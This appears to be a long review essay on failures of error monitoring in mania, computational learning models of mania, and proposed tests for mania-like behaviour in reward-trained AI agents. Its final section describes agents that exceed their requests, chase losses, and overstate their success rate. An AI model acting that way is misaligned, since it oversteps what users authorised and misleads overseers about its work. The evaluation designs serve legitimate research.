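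In healthy controls, the dip was larger after the most unfair offers than after the others. In manic patients, it did not differ significantly between the three kinds of offer, yet they evidently noticed the unfairness and reacted to it more strongly than controls did. They rejected 98% of the most unfair offers, compared with 60% for controls, and only about 3% of equal splits. The smaller dip after losses in Mason and colleagues' hypomania-prone students may likewise have little to do with how bad the losses seemed to them.

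### Changing behaviour after a loss

The Iowa Gambling Task is the best-known test of whether people adjust to their losses. Van Enkhuizen, Henry and colleagues present it in *Reduced Dopamine Transporter Functioning Induces High-Reward Risk-Preference Consistent with Bipolar Disorder* as a way to quantify the harmful decisions that people with bipolar disorder make. In the standard version, a player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. For every ten cards, the penalties average $1,250 in the $100 decks, a net loss of $250, and $250 in the $50 decks, a net gain of $250. Each pair has one deck with frequent small penalties and one with rare large ones. Players have to learn all this by playing, and healthy players usually move towards the profitable decks over the course of the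 game.

In an experiment published in 2008, 45 inpatients with acute mania took more cards from the losing decks than 45 healthy volunteers did, and the patients learned little from their losses. This is the most direct evidence that adjustment fails during mania.

A larger study makes it doubtful that mania is the cause. In *Trait-related decision-making impairment in the three phases of bipolar disorder*, Adida, Jollant and colleagues gave the task to 167 patients (45 manic, 32 depressed and 90 euthymic) and 150 healthy controls. All three patient groups took more cards than controls from the losing decks and did not differ significantly from one another. Adida and colleagues concluded that the impairment is a trait that persists whatever the person's mood. The manic group is the same size as in the 2008 experiment, so the two studies may share patients.

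The trait interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is not conclusive. The study compared different people in each phase rather than following the same people from one phase to another. The difference from controls was also clearer in the 45 manic patients (p < 0.001) than in the 90 euthymic ones (p < 0.05), even though an equal difference is normally easier to detect in a larger group. Mania may therefore make an existing weakness somewhat worse. Patients also made poorer choices if they had less education, more depressive symptoms or a family history of bipolar disorder, or if they took benzodiazepines, which are sedatives.

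Both patients and controls preferred decks with rare penalties to decks with frequent ones, which suggests that penalties did affect the patients' choices. In one of the losing decks, only one card in ten carries a penalty. A player who keeps returning to that deck may be reacting to how often they lose without keeping track of how much.

### Three ways to do badly at the gambling task

The total number of cards from losing decks does not reveal why someone chose them. Researchers have therefore fitted a model called the Expectancy–Valence model, which divides performance into three parts. The player first combines a card's gain and loss into a single value:

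v = (1 − w) × gain − w × loss

Here, w is the weight on losses, between 0 and 1. The player then moves the expectation for that deck towards the new value by a fraction of the prediction error, as a reinforcement learning agent does. A consistency parameter sets how reliably the player picks the deck with the highest expectation. A player can therefore do badly by giving losses too little weight, by learning too quickly or too slowly, or by choosing erratically despite good expectations.

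A card from a high-paying deck has an average gain of $100 and an average loss of $125, and a card from a low-paying deck has averages of $50 and $25. If gains and losses have equal weight (w = 0.5), the average values are −12.5 and +12.5, and the player learns to prefer the profitable decks. But if w, the weight on losses, is below one-third, the losing decks have the higher average value. A player who gives losses this little weight can learn perfectly and still end up choosing the losing decks, so low weight on losses needs to be separated from impaired learning.

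*Increased salience of gains versus decreased associative learning differentiate bipolar disorder* applied the model to 140 patients in remission, 70 with bipolar disorder and 70 with schizophrenia, and to 140 healthy people. As the title indicates, gains mattered more to the bipolar group. On this account, their problem was how they valued outcomes rather than an inability to learn.

During acute illness, the main problem may instead be erratic choice. *Allostasis as a Conceptual Framework Linking Bipolar Disorder and Addiction* describes a study of 14 acutely ill patients, 14 in remission and 25 controls, in which erratic choices characterised the acutely ill group. A player who chose entirely at random would take half the cards from the losing decks and would appear to have learned nothing from losses. Whether the losses had registered could not be determined from the total score.

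The same review describes an experiment that included 23 people with bipolar I disorder. Patients whose last episode was manic learned well from positive feedback but not from negative feedback, while those whose last episode was depressive showed the opposite pattern. The subgroups were small, but the result suggests that insensitivity to negative feedback may outlast a manic episode without being permanent. If so, a deficit in a euthymic patient could be left over from the last episode rather than a lifelong trait.

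The task itself is another source of uncertainty. In *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task Using Full Generative*, Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022) warn that behavioural tasks often have low test-retest reliability, so the same person may score quite differently on another occasion. In data from 50 people, they found that a full model of the choices gave much more reliable results than the traditional scoring. Low reliability makes it hard to detect relationships between gambling scores and individual symptoms, including mania.

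### Repeating mistakes and changing course too often

If manic patients ignored negative feedback, they should keep using strategies that no longer work. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures this. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learn after each card only whether they were right. The rule then changes without warning. Participants who keep using the old rule make perseverative errors.

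*Cognitive impairment in first-episode mania* (Daglas, Yücel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of people in their first manic episode. This group is useful to study because repeated episodes and years of medication have not yet affected the results. In one study, perseverative errors made up 19.2% of responses in 21 manic patients and 12.4% in 48 controls. But the patients also made more errors of other kinds, averaging 19.5 each compared with 13.1 for controls, so their difficulty was not specific to abandoning an old rule.

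First-episode patients also showed no general problem with stopping themselves. In another study, 16 patients had to withhold a response when they saw a stop signal. They succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 89% for 16 controls. The samples were small, and the researchers who tested the participants knew which of them were patients.

Other experiments have found that manic patients change course too readily. Ryu describes a gambling experiment in which they scored poorly because they kept switching strategy. Ryu also cites a 2004 study by Minassian, Paulus and Perry, whose title reports "increased sensitivity to error" in acute mania. When a choice between two options often turned out wrong, the patients in that study switched options more than usual. This suggests that they registered at least some of their errors, since a higher error rate probably wouldn't have had this effect otherwise.

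People can be extra sensitive to errors and still learn poorly from them. If an option is rewarded 80% of the time, someone who reacts to every loss by abandoning it will do worse than someone who tolerates occasional losses. To adjust well, people have to combine many outcomes and judge whether a loss is bad luck or a sign that something has changed. Manic patients may react to individual losses but fail to do this. That would also fit their avoidance of frequent penalties in the gambling task, though no single experiment has tested the whole explanation.

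Ivanova, Germanova and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-specific changes in prefrontal activity associated with maladaptive belief updating in volatile*, found a similar mixture in 22 euthymic patients and 27 controls. On each of 320 trials, participants chose one of two sequences of finger presses to win points. The sequence more likely to win changed every 26 to 38 trials. In the researchers' model, the change in a person's belief about a sequence equals the prediction error multiplied by their current uncertainty, so the same surprise has more effect on someone who is less sure.

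The patients won less often than controls and were less likely to repeat an action that had just won. According to the model, they expected the odds to change more often, and this made their choices more random. They also revised their beliefs more slowly than controls, even though expecting frequent change should make people revise them quickly.

The patients updated slowly while euthymic, so slow updating does not require mania. The study can't show what happens in people with a history of mania, because 17 of the 22 patients had bipolar II disorder, which excludes past manic episodes. All 22 had most recently had a depressive episode, and 19 were taking psychiatric medication. Ivanova and colleagues also cite a finding that euthymic patients who updated their beliefs less after positive feedback were more likely to relapse. This doesn't fit the simple view that people with bipolar disorder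 learn too much from success and too little from failure.

### Knowing that one's judgement is impaired

*Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder Type* (Chang and Huang, 2025) studied insight in 52 people in hospital in Taiwan for a manic episode. Clinicians rated the patients' awareness of their illness and its symptoms, and the patients filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to illness and treatment. Patients with more severe mania had poorer insight. The correlation between severity and the clinicians' rating was high, at 0.81.

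Part of this correlation comes from the way the insight scale is scored. For each symptom, a patient scores 0 if the symptom is absent, 1 if they are fully aware of it and 5 if they are unaware of it. A patient with fewer symptoms will therefore get a better insight score even if their awareness is no better. The mania scale also includes an item on insight, so the two scales overlap. Three general items on the insight scale depend much less on the number of symptoms, because they concern awareness of the illness, its social consequences and the effects of medication. After adjusting for two cognitive tests, their correlation with severity was 0.37, and the correlation for the patients' own questionnaire was similar, at 0.35. These lower figures are probably closer to the true relationship.

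Chang and Huang also waited until patients were stable enough to interview, on average 22 days after admission. By then the average mania score was 12.9, which they class as mild, so the study largely missed the most severe stage of the episode. It also had only about half the patients they calculated they needed.

Poor insight seems to be partly separate from poor cognitive performance. In Chang and Huang's sample, patients who did better on a short test of frontal lobe function had somewhat worse insight, but this relationship disappeared once the analysis included the severity of mania. *Cognitive insight and introspective accuracy in individuals with bipolar disorder* (Wels, Dalkner and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 65 patients in which the 11 who were manic had poorer insight than the depressed and euthymic patients, although the groups did not differ in cognitive performance.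 However, impairments in speed and inhibition did help predict who lacked insight.

A patient may accept the diagnosis without recognising that their judgement is impaired, and so still consider an extravagant purchase sensible. Measures of introspective accuracy are therefore more relevant here than measures of insight into illness, because they compare how well people think they did on a test with how well they actually did. Wels and colleagues found only five studies on insight or introspective accuracy that also tested cognition, and two of those had overlapping samples. In one study, 67 people with bipolar disorder overestimated their performance on a card-sorting test by about 50%. In another, depressed patients underestimated their abilities.

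This contrast suggests that self-assessment rises and falls with mood, but it comes from different studies that used different tasks. Of the five studies, only the one with 11 manic patients separated the phases of the illness, and it measured insight rather than the accuracy of patients' estimates. There is therefore little direct evidence that people become more overconfident about their performance when they become manic. Healthy people also misjudge their performance, though usually less.

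In the 2008 gambling experiment, a group of symptoms associated with lack of insight predicted poorer choices among the 45 manic inpatients. Perhaps people who don't doubt their own judgement see no reason to change a losing strategy. Alternatively, more severe illness may cause both the lack of insight and the poor choices.

### Which failures belong to mania

Of the levels of error monitoring, insight has the strongest evidence of failing because of mania. It is worse in mania than in other phases and worse when symptoms are more severe, and Chang and Huang cite earlier studies in which it improved as patients recovered. There is also good evidence that bipolar disorder involves a problem with adjustment, but much of that problem may be present before and after a manic episode. It is also better described as difficulty using losses than as failure to react to them.

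Manic patients show unusual brain responses to outcomes, but their behaviour suggests that they often do register bad ones. The evidence does not support a general deficit in detecting errors in bipolar disorder, and the main study did not test people during mania, so it would be wrong to assume that a manic person fails to notice their slips.

Medication especially complicates research on detection and outcome. The manic patients in these experiments were heavily medicated, while the experiment on unmedicated people tested healthy students. Researchers can hardly withhold treatment from severely manic patients for a study, but they could give the same patients all four kinds of test during an episode and again after recovery, while recording changes in medication.

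If poor adjustment is mostly a lasting trait, mania may make it more harmful without making the adjustment itself much poorer. A person who learns slowly from losses may come to little harm while well, since they take few large risks and may ask others for advice. In a manic episode they take more risks and see less reason to ask, so the same slow learning can do them far more harm.

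## Writing the mechanism as a learning rule

The reward theory of mania describes a loop in which success makes rewards more attractive, so the person strives harder and succeeds more. The verbal description doesn't specify whether this loop would die away, swing back and forth or grow without limit, but equations can be used to find out, at least for a simplified agent. Two models express the loop mathematically by each adding one quantity to the learning rule for reward prediction errors. One adds mood, which changes how large a reward seems, and the other adds confidence, which changes how much the agent expects from the future.

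### Mood as a running average of surprises

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood tracks whether rewards have recently been better or worse than expected. It cites a gambling experiment, repeated by smartphone with 18,420 people, in which participants' happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected rather than on how much they had earned.

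They argue that such a mood is useful. An animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row has reason to think that fruit is plentiful everywhere. If its good mood makes each new fruit seem slightly better than it is, the animal raises its expectations for the remaining trees faster. Problems begin when the effect is too strong or lasts too long.

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had already put the idea into equations. On each trial, an agent that expects a reward of v receives a reward of r while in mood m:

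perceived reward = r × fᵐ

δ = perceived reward − v

h ← h + ηₕ(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

v ← v + ηᵥδ

The prediction error, δ, compares the expectation with the reward as the agent perceives it, not with the actual reward. Momentum, h, is a running average of recent prediction errors. The function tanh maps it to a mood between −1 (the worst possible) and 1 (the best). The learning rates ηₕ and ηᵥ set how quickly momentum and expectation change, respectively. The rule has no term for future reward because each trial stands alone.

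The parameter f sets the strength of the mood bias. If f is 1, mood doesn't change how large a reward seems. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best mood and 8.3 in the worst.

### Six trials by hand

Eldar and Niv simulated an agent that receives a reward of 10 on every trial. Its expectation and mood start at zero, and both learning rates are 0.1. The equations give these results for the first six trials:

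| Trial | Error, no bias | New expectation, no bias | Perceived reward, f = 1.2 | Error, f = 1.2 | New mood, f = 1.2 | New expectation, f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 1.90 | 11.49 | 10.49 | 0.96 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 2.71 | 11.91 | 9.86 | 0.99 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 3.44 | 11.98 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 4.10 | 11.99 | 8.06 | 1.00 | 4.74 |
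| 6 | 5.90 | 4.69 | 12.00 | 7.26 | 1.00 | 5.46 |

The two agents' errors first differ on trial 2. The first reward raises h to 1 and mood to 0.76, so the biased agent perceives the second reward as 10 × 1.2^0.76, or 11.49. It expected 1, so its error is 10.49, which is larger than its first error even though its expectation has risen. The unbiased agent's errors shrink by a tenth on every trial.

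Without the bias, the expectation approaches 10 and stays there. With the bias, it passes 10 on trial 18 and peaks at about 11.6 around trial 35. Between those trials, the agent always receives less than it expects but still registers a positive prediction error, because it perceives the reward of 10 as almost 12. This is a failure at the outcome level of error monitoring, because the agent processes every result but computes an error with the wrong sign.

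As the agent's expectation catches up with the reward it perceives, the surprises shrink and mood drifts back towards neutral. The same reward then starts to fall short of expectation, and mood drops below zero around trial 46. After that, the agent perceives the reward as smaller than it is, and the process runs in reverse.

Eldar and Niv show that the swings never die out if

f > e^[(1/r)(1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ)]

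With a reward of 10 and equal learning rates, the critical value of f is e^0.2, or about 1.22. They illustrate lasting swings with an f of 1.2, which is slightly too low by their own formula. In the equations as printed, swings at that setting should shrink by about a fifth with each cycle of roughly 63 trials. Above the critical value, swings continue indefinitely but stay bounded, because mood can't exceed 1 and the expectation can't exceed r × f.

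The formula also implies that slow learning is destabilising. If expectations change at a tenth of the speed of momentum, the critical f drops to about 1.12. Ivanova and colleagues' finding that euthymic patients revise their beliefs slowly would fit this, although most of their patients had bipolar II disorder.

An agent that already expects exactly 10 stays stable at any value of f, because it has no errors to amplify. In the model, the first swing therefore requires an unexpected event, which fits the evidence that attaining a goal can precede manic symptoms.

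### Evidence that mood changes the value of a reward

One half of the loop, the claim that prediction errors change mood, has good support. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,043 people in five experiments, four of which included a gambling task with repeated happiness ratings. In all four, prediction errors affected happiness more than the expected value of the gamble did. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors. The study did not measure mania or test the other half of the loop, in which mood changes how people value later rewards.

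Eldar and Niv tested that other half in an experiment with 56 people, who learned by trial and error which slot machines paid out 25 cents most often. They then won or lost $7 in a wheel of fortune draw and learned about a new set of machines. In a final test, they chose between equally rewarding machines from before and after the draw.

Among people with high scores for hypomanic traits, those who had won the $7 preferred the later machines and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. Low scorers showed no such bias. The value of f that best fitted a person's choices also rose with their trait score, but the correlation was only 0.30. The evidence for biased choices was borderline (p = 0.05) in each of the two groups. The researchers acknowledge that the bias could have a different cause unrelated to mood, which is that extra money is worth more to some people after a gain. A single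 win or loss also cannot show whether a person's mood would keep swinging.

Michely, Eldar and colleagues came closer to manipulating the loop itself in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (2020). They randomly assigned 64 healthy volunteers to take the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo for a week, and used a similar wheel of fortune. Citalopram did not change how much a win improved people's mood, but it increased their preference for images they had learned about after a win. It had no such effect after a loss. The drug appears to strengthen the effect of good mood on perceived reward without changing the effect of reward on mood. This might help explain how antidepressants can trigger mania, but the study did not include people with bipolar disorder.

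### The test in patients

*Misperceiving Momentum* reports a direct test of the model in 21 people with bipolar disorder, none of them in a major mood episode, and 21 controls. During a brain scan, participants played 272 rounds of roulette with a 25% or 75% chance of winning £3 or £9. The odds were displayed, so participants had nothing to learn, and the researchers could not estimate each person's f from their choices. They instead used the average f from Eldar and Niv's participants with high hypomanic traits to calculate the biased and unbiased prediction errors for each round, then checked whether activity in the ventral striatum followed the difference between the two.

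The effect was medium-sized and significant in the bipolar group (d = 0.54, p = 0.006), but small and not significant in the controls (d = 0.18, p = 0.22). A significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and the direct comparison was not significant (p = 0.075). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.15. If the true difference is as large as the observed one (d = 0.46), a study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

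The striatal effect did not depend on patients' current symptoms. The model would predict this if f is a stable trait, since only mood has to rise and fall, and f need not increase during mania. However, the researchers collected no mood ratings during the game, so they could not check that their calculated momentum matched how people felt.

Another failed prediction was that patients would have stronger coupling between the striatum and the anterior insula, a region that tracks momentum. As momentum rose, coupling became stronger in controls but weaker in patients, a large difference (d = 1.07). The researchers suggest that the insula may normally put rewards in context rather than bias them, but they call this speculative. The study therefore gives the model modest support and leaves open where in the brain the bias arises.

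### A missing brake, and other rivals

The momentum model attributes mood swings to a process that amplifies them, but the same swings could come from weakness in a process that normally restrains them. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* considers both possibilities. It found that people at low risk of bipolar disorder become more cautious after a win, giving more weight to possible losses than they do after a loss, and that this adjustment is weaker in patients and people at risk.

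Patients in a manic episode could lack the caution that normally follows a win, or wins could increase their appetite for risk enough to outweigh that caution. A study that followed patients into an episode might distinguish the two. If the caution is only missing, wins should stop affecting the next choice, whereas if wins increase the appetite for risk, patients should take more risks after a win than after a loss.

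*A Dynamical Bifurcation Model of Bipolar Disorder Based on Learned Expectation* (Chang and Chou, 2018) also contrasts the momentum model with earlier mathematical models of the behavioural approach system. Those earlier models have two stable states, mania and depression, and a person moves between them only when pushed by an event or random disturbance. In Chang and Chou's version of the momentum model, mood cycles by itself once f × ηₘ exceeds ηᵥ + k, where ηₘ is the rate at which surprises change mood and k is the rate at which mood returns to normal. If close monitoring found that patients' moods never reversed without an outside push, that would count against the momentum model.

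The basic equations predict both mania and depression, but Chang and Chou show that unequal reactions to good and bad events can produce one without the other. This makes the model more realistic but harder to test. Patients who have mania but never depression would be harder to use as evidence against it, unless researchers measure those reactions before they know the course of the illness.

Eldar and Niv multiply the reward by fᵐ, which also creates a problem with losses. In the best mood, a loss of 10 would seem like a loss of 12, but a theory of mania needs losses to seem smaller, if anything. Chang and Chou instead add mood to the reward, which makes losses seem smaller in a good mood. Eldar and Niv found similar swings with addition, so researchers can't use the swings to tell which version is right, but they could test how people react to losses in different moods.

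The model's largest omission is action. In these simulations, the agent's actions don't affect the reward. The agent doesn't choose goals, exert effort or raise its stakes, so the model can explain inflated expectations but not the excessive goal pursuit that defines mania.

### An agent whose confidence grows with success

Li and Radulescu (2024), in *Dynamic self-efficacy as a computational mechanism of mania emergence*, start from pursuit instead. Their agent uses Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, give the usual prediction error as

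δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where "max" picks the best action available in the next state. Li and Radulescu add self-efficacy, w, which stands for the agent's belief that it will be able to take that best action:

δ = r + γ × w × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

w ← w + λδ

Here λ is the learning rate for self-efficacy. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.6. An agent with a fixed w of 1 is an ordinary Q-learner. When outcomes are better than expected, w rises and the agent expects more from every future step.

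In the printed equation, negative errors can lower w, but the accompanying text describes λ as sensitivity to positive errors. The difference matters for a model of mania because an agent that learns only from positive errors can never lose confidence. The calculations below use the equation as printed.

The agents moved around two grids of 100 squares. In one, they started in a corner, earned 1 point for reaching the opposite corner and lost 0.5 points for trying to leave the grid. Training lasted 200 episodes of up to 200 steps. Li and Radulescu compared agents with a λ of 0, 0.0001 and 0.00015. Agents with a higher λ finished with higher confidence, and the value of the goal spread further back towards the start. Li and Radulescu liken this to the way people prone to mania generalise from one success to expect others. They also predict that such agents would respond faster, but the simulation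 did not measure response time.

The other grid offered a choice between a corner worth 1.5 points and one worth 4. Both squares next to the 4-point corner carried a 2-point penalty, so an agent had to take that penalty once to get there. Agents with a fixed w learned to head for either corner. Those with a λ of 0.00005 or 0.00008 tended more strongly to head for the larger reward despite the penalty. Li and Radulescu liken this to the pursuit of difficult goals in people prone to mania.

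However, the goal with the higher cost was also the better one, since it yielded a net 2 points. Discounting hides most of this advantage. From the starting square, a direct route to the larger reward has a discounted value of about 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the smaller one. If w is 1.05, the values become 0.90 and 0.76. The more confident agent is choosing the goal with more total reward, so the result is evidence of persistence rather than poor judgement. An agent that pursued a goal worth less than its cost would match mania more closely.

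### Why the agent tips over

When Li and Radulescu raised λ to 0.0002 in the grid with a single goal, the agent's confidence rose steadily, then shot up late in training to a limit they had imposed. The highest values moved away from the goal to other squares, until the agent's preferred moves formed a closed loop and trapped it in squares that contained no reward. Li and Radulescu compare the extreme confidence to grandiosity, the moving peak in value to distractibility, and the circling to compulsive behaviour.

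They report this tipping point from their simulations. The following working, which is not theirs, shows why it occurs. Suppose that the squares around a loop all have the same value, Q, and none gives a reward. Each step then produces an error of

δ = 0.9wQ − Q = (0.9w − 1)Q

If w is 1, the error is −0.1Q, so the false value shrinks at every step. This is how discounting normally stops an agent from valuing a route that leads nowhere. But if w is greater than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, the error is positive, and the agent treats each move from one worthless square to another as a success.

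With w at 1.2, the error is 0.08Q. At a learning rate of 0.6, each pass around the loop adds 0.048Q, which multiplies the values by 1.048. An agent in a four-square loop could make 50 passes in a 200-step episode, and the values would grow about tenfold. If they started at 1, w would rise only from 1.2 to about 1.213. But the next episode would start with these larger values, so w would rise more than ten times as much, which explains why the escalation looks gradual and then sudden.

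The equations also show how w gets as far as 1.11. On every step, the same error changes both Q and w, by 0.6δ and 0.0002δ. Any gain in w is therefore 1/3,000 of the gain in a value. If w starts at 1 and all the values start at zero, then until w reaches its limit

w = 1 + (sum of all Q-values) / 3,000

This agent's confidence, w, is the sum of its learned values on a different scale. For w to reach 1.11, the values have to add up to about 333. The first grid has 396 values, one for each of the four moves from the 99 squares other than the goal. If the agent fully learns them with w fixed at 1, they add up to about 147, enough to raise w to 1.05. But a higher w raises the values, which raises w again.

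Whether this process stops depends on λ. Assuming that the agent fully learns the value of every move and stays in place when it tries to leave the grid, the process settles at a w of about 1.06 when λ is 0.00015, but does not settle at any w below 1.11 when λ is 0.0002. The threshold is about 0.00018, which is between the highest rate at which Li and Radulescu report stable learning and the rate at which they saw runaway confidence.

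Below the tipping point, rising confidence only partly offsets the agent's discounting, so it values distant rewards closer to their full worth. Above it, the agent values rewards more the further away they are. A small difference in sensitivity can therefore separate an ambitious agent from one that no longer responds to its results. The critical λ would change with a different grid or reward, so 0.0002 has no special meaning for people.

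### What human data could refute the confidence model

Since w multiplies the discount factor, growing confidence should make people more willing to wait for a larger reward as they become manic. If they came to prefer smaller, immediate rewards instead, this would count strongly against the model. *Misperceiving Momentum* already gives some reason for doubt, because its patients scored much higher than controls for impulsivity, which the researchers describe as including a focus on immediate rewards. But impulsivity was measured with a questionnaire, and a better test would offer the same people delayed rewards before and during an episode.

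In the model, any positive prediction error raises w, whether the agent earned the reward or got it by luck. But self-efficacy normally means belief in one's own ability, so a success through skill should raise it more than a lottery win. An experiment could give people equally surprising rewards from a test of skill and from a random draw, then ask how well they expect to do at another task. If only the skilled success raised their confidence, the model would need a way to distinguish earned rewards from lucky ones.

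The locked loop poorly matches how manic patients behave in gambling experiments. Ryu notes that some patients score badly because they keep switching strategy. Patients may chase one goal for weeks yet switch often within a short task, but the model has no mechanism that would produce both.

The model also can't explain how an episode ends. Once 0.9w exceeds 1, circling keeps producing success, and only the imposed limit stops the growth, but in the momentum model, rising expectations eventually end the high, and depression follows. Neither model includes sleep, and neither lets the agent set a harder goal after reaching an easier one. Dubey and colleagues give their agents an aspiration level, which speeds up learning but harms performance when it is too high. But the designer chooses that level, so it doesn't rise with success.

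### No variable for insight

Both models can produce overconfidence, but neither includes the ability to recognise it. The momentum agent receives only the perceived reward. It has no estimate of its own mood bias, so it can't distinguish a reward of 12 from a reward of 10 perceived in a good mood. An agent with access to f and m could recover the true reward by dividing out the bias. Researchers could model insight as the fraction of the bias that the agent removes, then test whether that fraction falls as mood rises, as poor insight in severe mania might suggest, or is always low.

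As an even simpler check, Li and Radulescu's agent could count how often it reaches the goal and compare the result with what its confidence implies. In the loop, the count would stay at zero while w climbed. The equations don't include this comparison, because the agent judges its ability only by the prediction error, which its confidence has already inflated.

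## Turning the clinical signs into tests

To test an agent for mania-like behaviour, evaluators choose a few signs of mania and decide in advance how to measure each one and how large a change would count. They then give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after reward training. If the scores differ, they run further tests to check whether the difference has a more ordinary explanation.

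Five signs lend themselves to measurement in agents that act over many steps:

| Sign in mania | What to measure in the agent | Mania-like change after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless betting and spending | Stakes after a win and after a loss of the same size | Stakes rise more after wins or fall less after losses |
| Expanding plans | How often the agent raises its own target or acts beyond the request | It does so more often, even when the request has a clear end point |
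| Carrying on with a failing scheme | Chance of repeating an action after one, two or three failures | It repeats the action more than the odds justify |
| Inflated confidence | Claimed success rate minus actual success rate | The gap widens |
| Poor use of evidence about one's own mistakes | How often the agent changes its approach after seeing an error | It does so less often |

A change in only one row of the table is not enough, since many healthy people are overconfident or bet too much. A diagnosis of mania requires several signs together, and an agent should likewise show several of these changes at the same stage of training.

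### Stakes and goals

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measures stakes as the bet divided by the current balance. It defines loss chasing as the average proportional rise in this ratio after a loss, counting any fall as zero.

An agent can score on this measure without chasing losses. If it has $100, bets $10, loses and bets $10 again, the ratio of its bet to its balance rises from 0.10 to 0.11 although the bet is the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The measure also counts falls in the ratio as zero, so an agent that raises its stake after half its losses and cuts it after the other half still appears to chase losses. A test for mania should include the falls and report stakes in dollars.

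A rise in stakes after wins would depart more clearly from ordinary behaviour than a rise after losses. In the gambling experiments in *Winning and Losing*, people took more risks after a loss and fewer after a win, so higher stakes after losses would not be a distinctive sign of mania.

Reactions to wins and losses can be compared fairly only if the wins and losses are the same size. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine, a $10 bet either gains $20 or loses $10, and it loses 70% of the time. A model might therefore react differently to wins and losses because the wins are larger and rarer. *Blunted Loss Reactivity in Subclinical Bipolarity During Risky Choice* (Kasikci, Yilmazbas and Çeliköz, 2026) used a more balanced design with 55 adults, fixing the results of 40 coin tosses in advance so that everyone had two rounds each of low losses, high losses, low wins and high wins.

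With an agent, evaluators can also run the same checkpoint through two versions of one decision. Its balance rises from $80 to $100 after a win in one version and falls from $120 to $100 after a loss in the other. The next bet starts from the same balance in both, and if the win and the loss were equally likely, they are equally surprising.

For goals, Lee and colleagues use a "moving-target rate", the share of games in which a model raises its target during play. For software agents, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) includes a scenario in which the user only asks how or why something works, so any change to the files goes beyond the request. Another model scores how far the agent exceeded its instructions, from 1 to 10.

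The request in a test has to leave the agent room for restraint, because an agent told to make as much money as possible has no limit to exceed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overstepping as a matter of authorisation rather than capability, and tests it only on ordinary tasks that an agent could complete within its limits.

Increased activity alone does not count as a sign either. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared 30 pairs of records of the same tasks from before and after reward training, and found more exploration and self-correction afterwards. If we only counted actions, we could mistake this change for manic energy.

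The questionnaire that measures people's extreme ambitions is less useful for testing agents. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that high scores predict the onset of bipolar disorder, but an agent has no life in which to pursue fame, so its answers would mostly reflect the text it learned from.

### Persistence, claims and changes of approach

Trying again after a failure is often sensible, so evaluators need to know how many attempts the odds justify. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they could calculate this exactly. A key normally opens a chest four times in five. In a small share of games, ν, the lock has changed and only another tool will work. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

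π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ]

If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that the agent is facing a changed lock is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. Switching tools becomes the better choice at about 44%, so an ideal agent switches after the key fails twice. If 30% of locks have changed, it should switch after one failure.

An agent is therefore too persistent only if it keeps trying the key beyond that point. Reward training made small language models choose more decisively in whichever direction was rewarded, and a simple count of repeated attempts might have missed this effect.

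In most real tasks, nobody knows these odds. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a simpler rule, counting an action as repetitive when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same inputs for at least three turns in a row. This rule catches loops but misses an agent that sticks to a failing plan while changing a minor detail each time.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence by subtracting the actual success rate from the average predicted chance of success. An agent that predicts 60% for every task and succeeds at 60% of them scores zero on this measure, but its predictions do not help to identify the failures. Evaluators should therefore also check whether an agent gives higher predictions for the tasks it completes. Kaddour and colleagues obtained the predictions from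 a separate agent built on the same model, but a prediction from the agent that did the work would be a closer counterpart to manic overconfidence.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents change their approach. Each of its 40 simulated robot tasks has a hidden trap that makes the obvious method fail. In one, a key will not turn clockwise, and the agent has to try turning it the other way. The agent is not told whether it has succeeded until it declares that it has finished or runs out of steps, so evaluators can compare its claim with the result.

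After an attempt fails, Xie and colleagues give fresh agents different amounts of information: only that the attempt failed, the measured error, the hidden cause, or the solution. If an agent succeeds only after learning the cause, it had the necessary skill but had not worked out what went wrong. They also test an agent with no memory of the first attempt on the same task. If an agent that remembers the attempt does better, it has learned from the failure rather than been luckier the second time.

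Evaluators must decide in advance what counts as a new approach. For example, turning a key the other way should count, but turning it harder in the same direction should not. The people or models that classify the attempts should not be told which checkpoint produced them.

### The comparisons a test needs

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) uses Tülu 3, an openly available family of language models with checkpoints after three stages: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reward training on checkable tasks. To measure the effects of reward training, evaluators have to compare the last two checkpoints. Comparing the first with the last would also include the effects of preference training.

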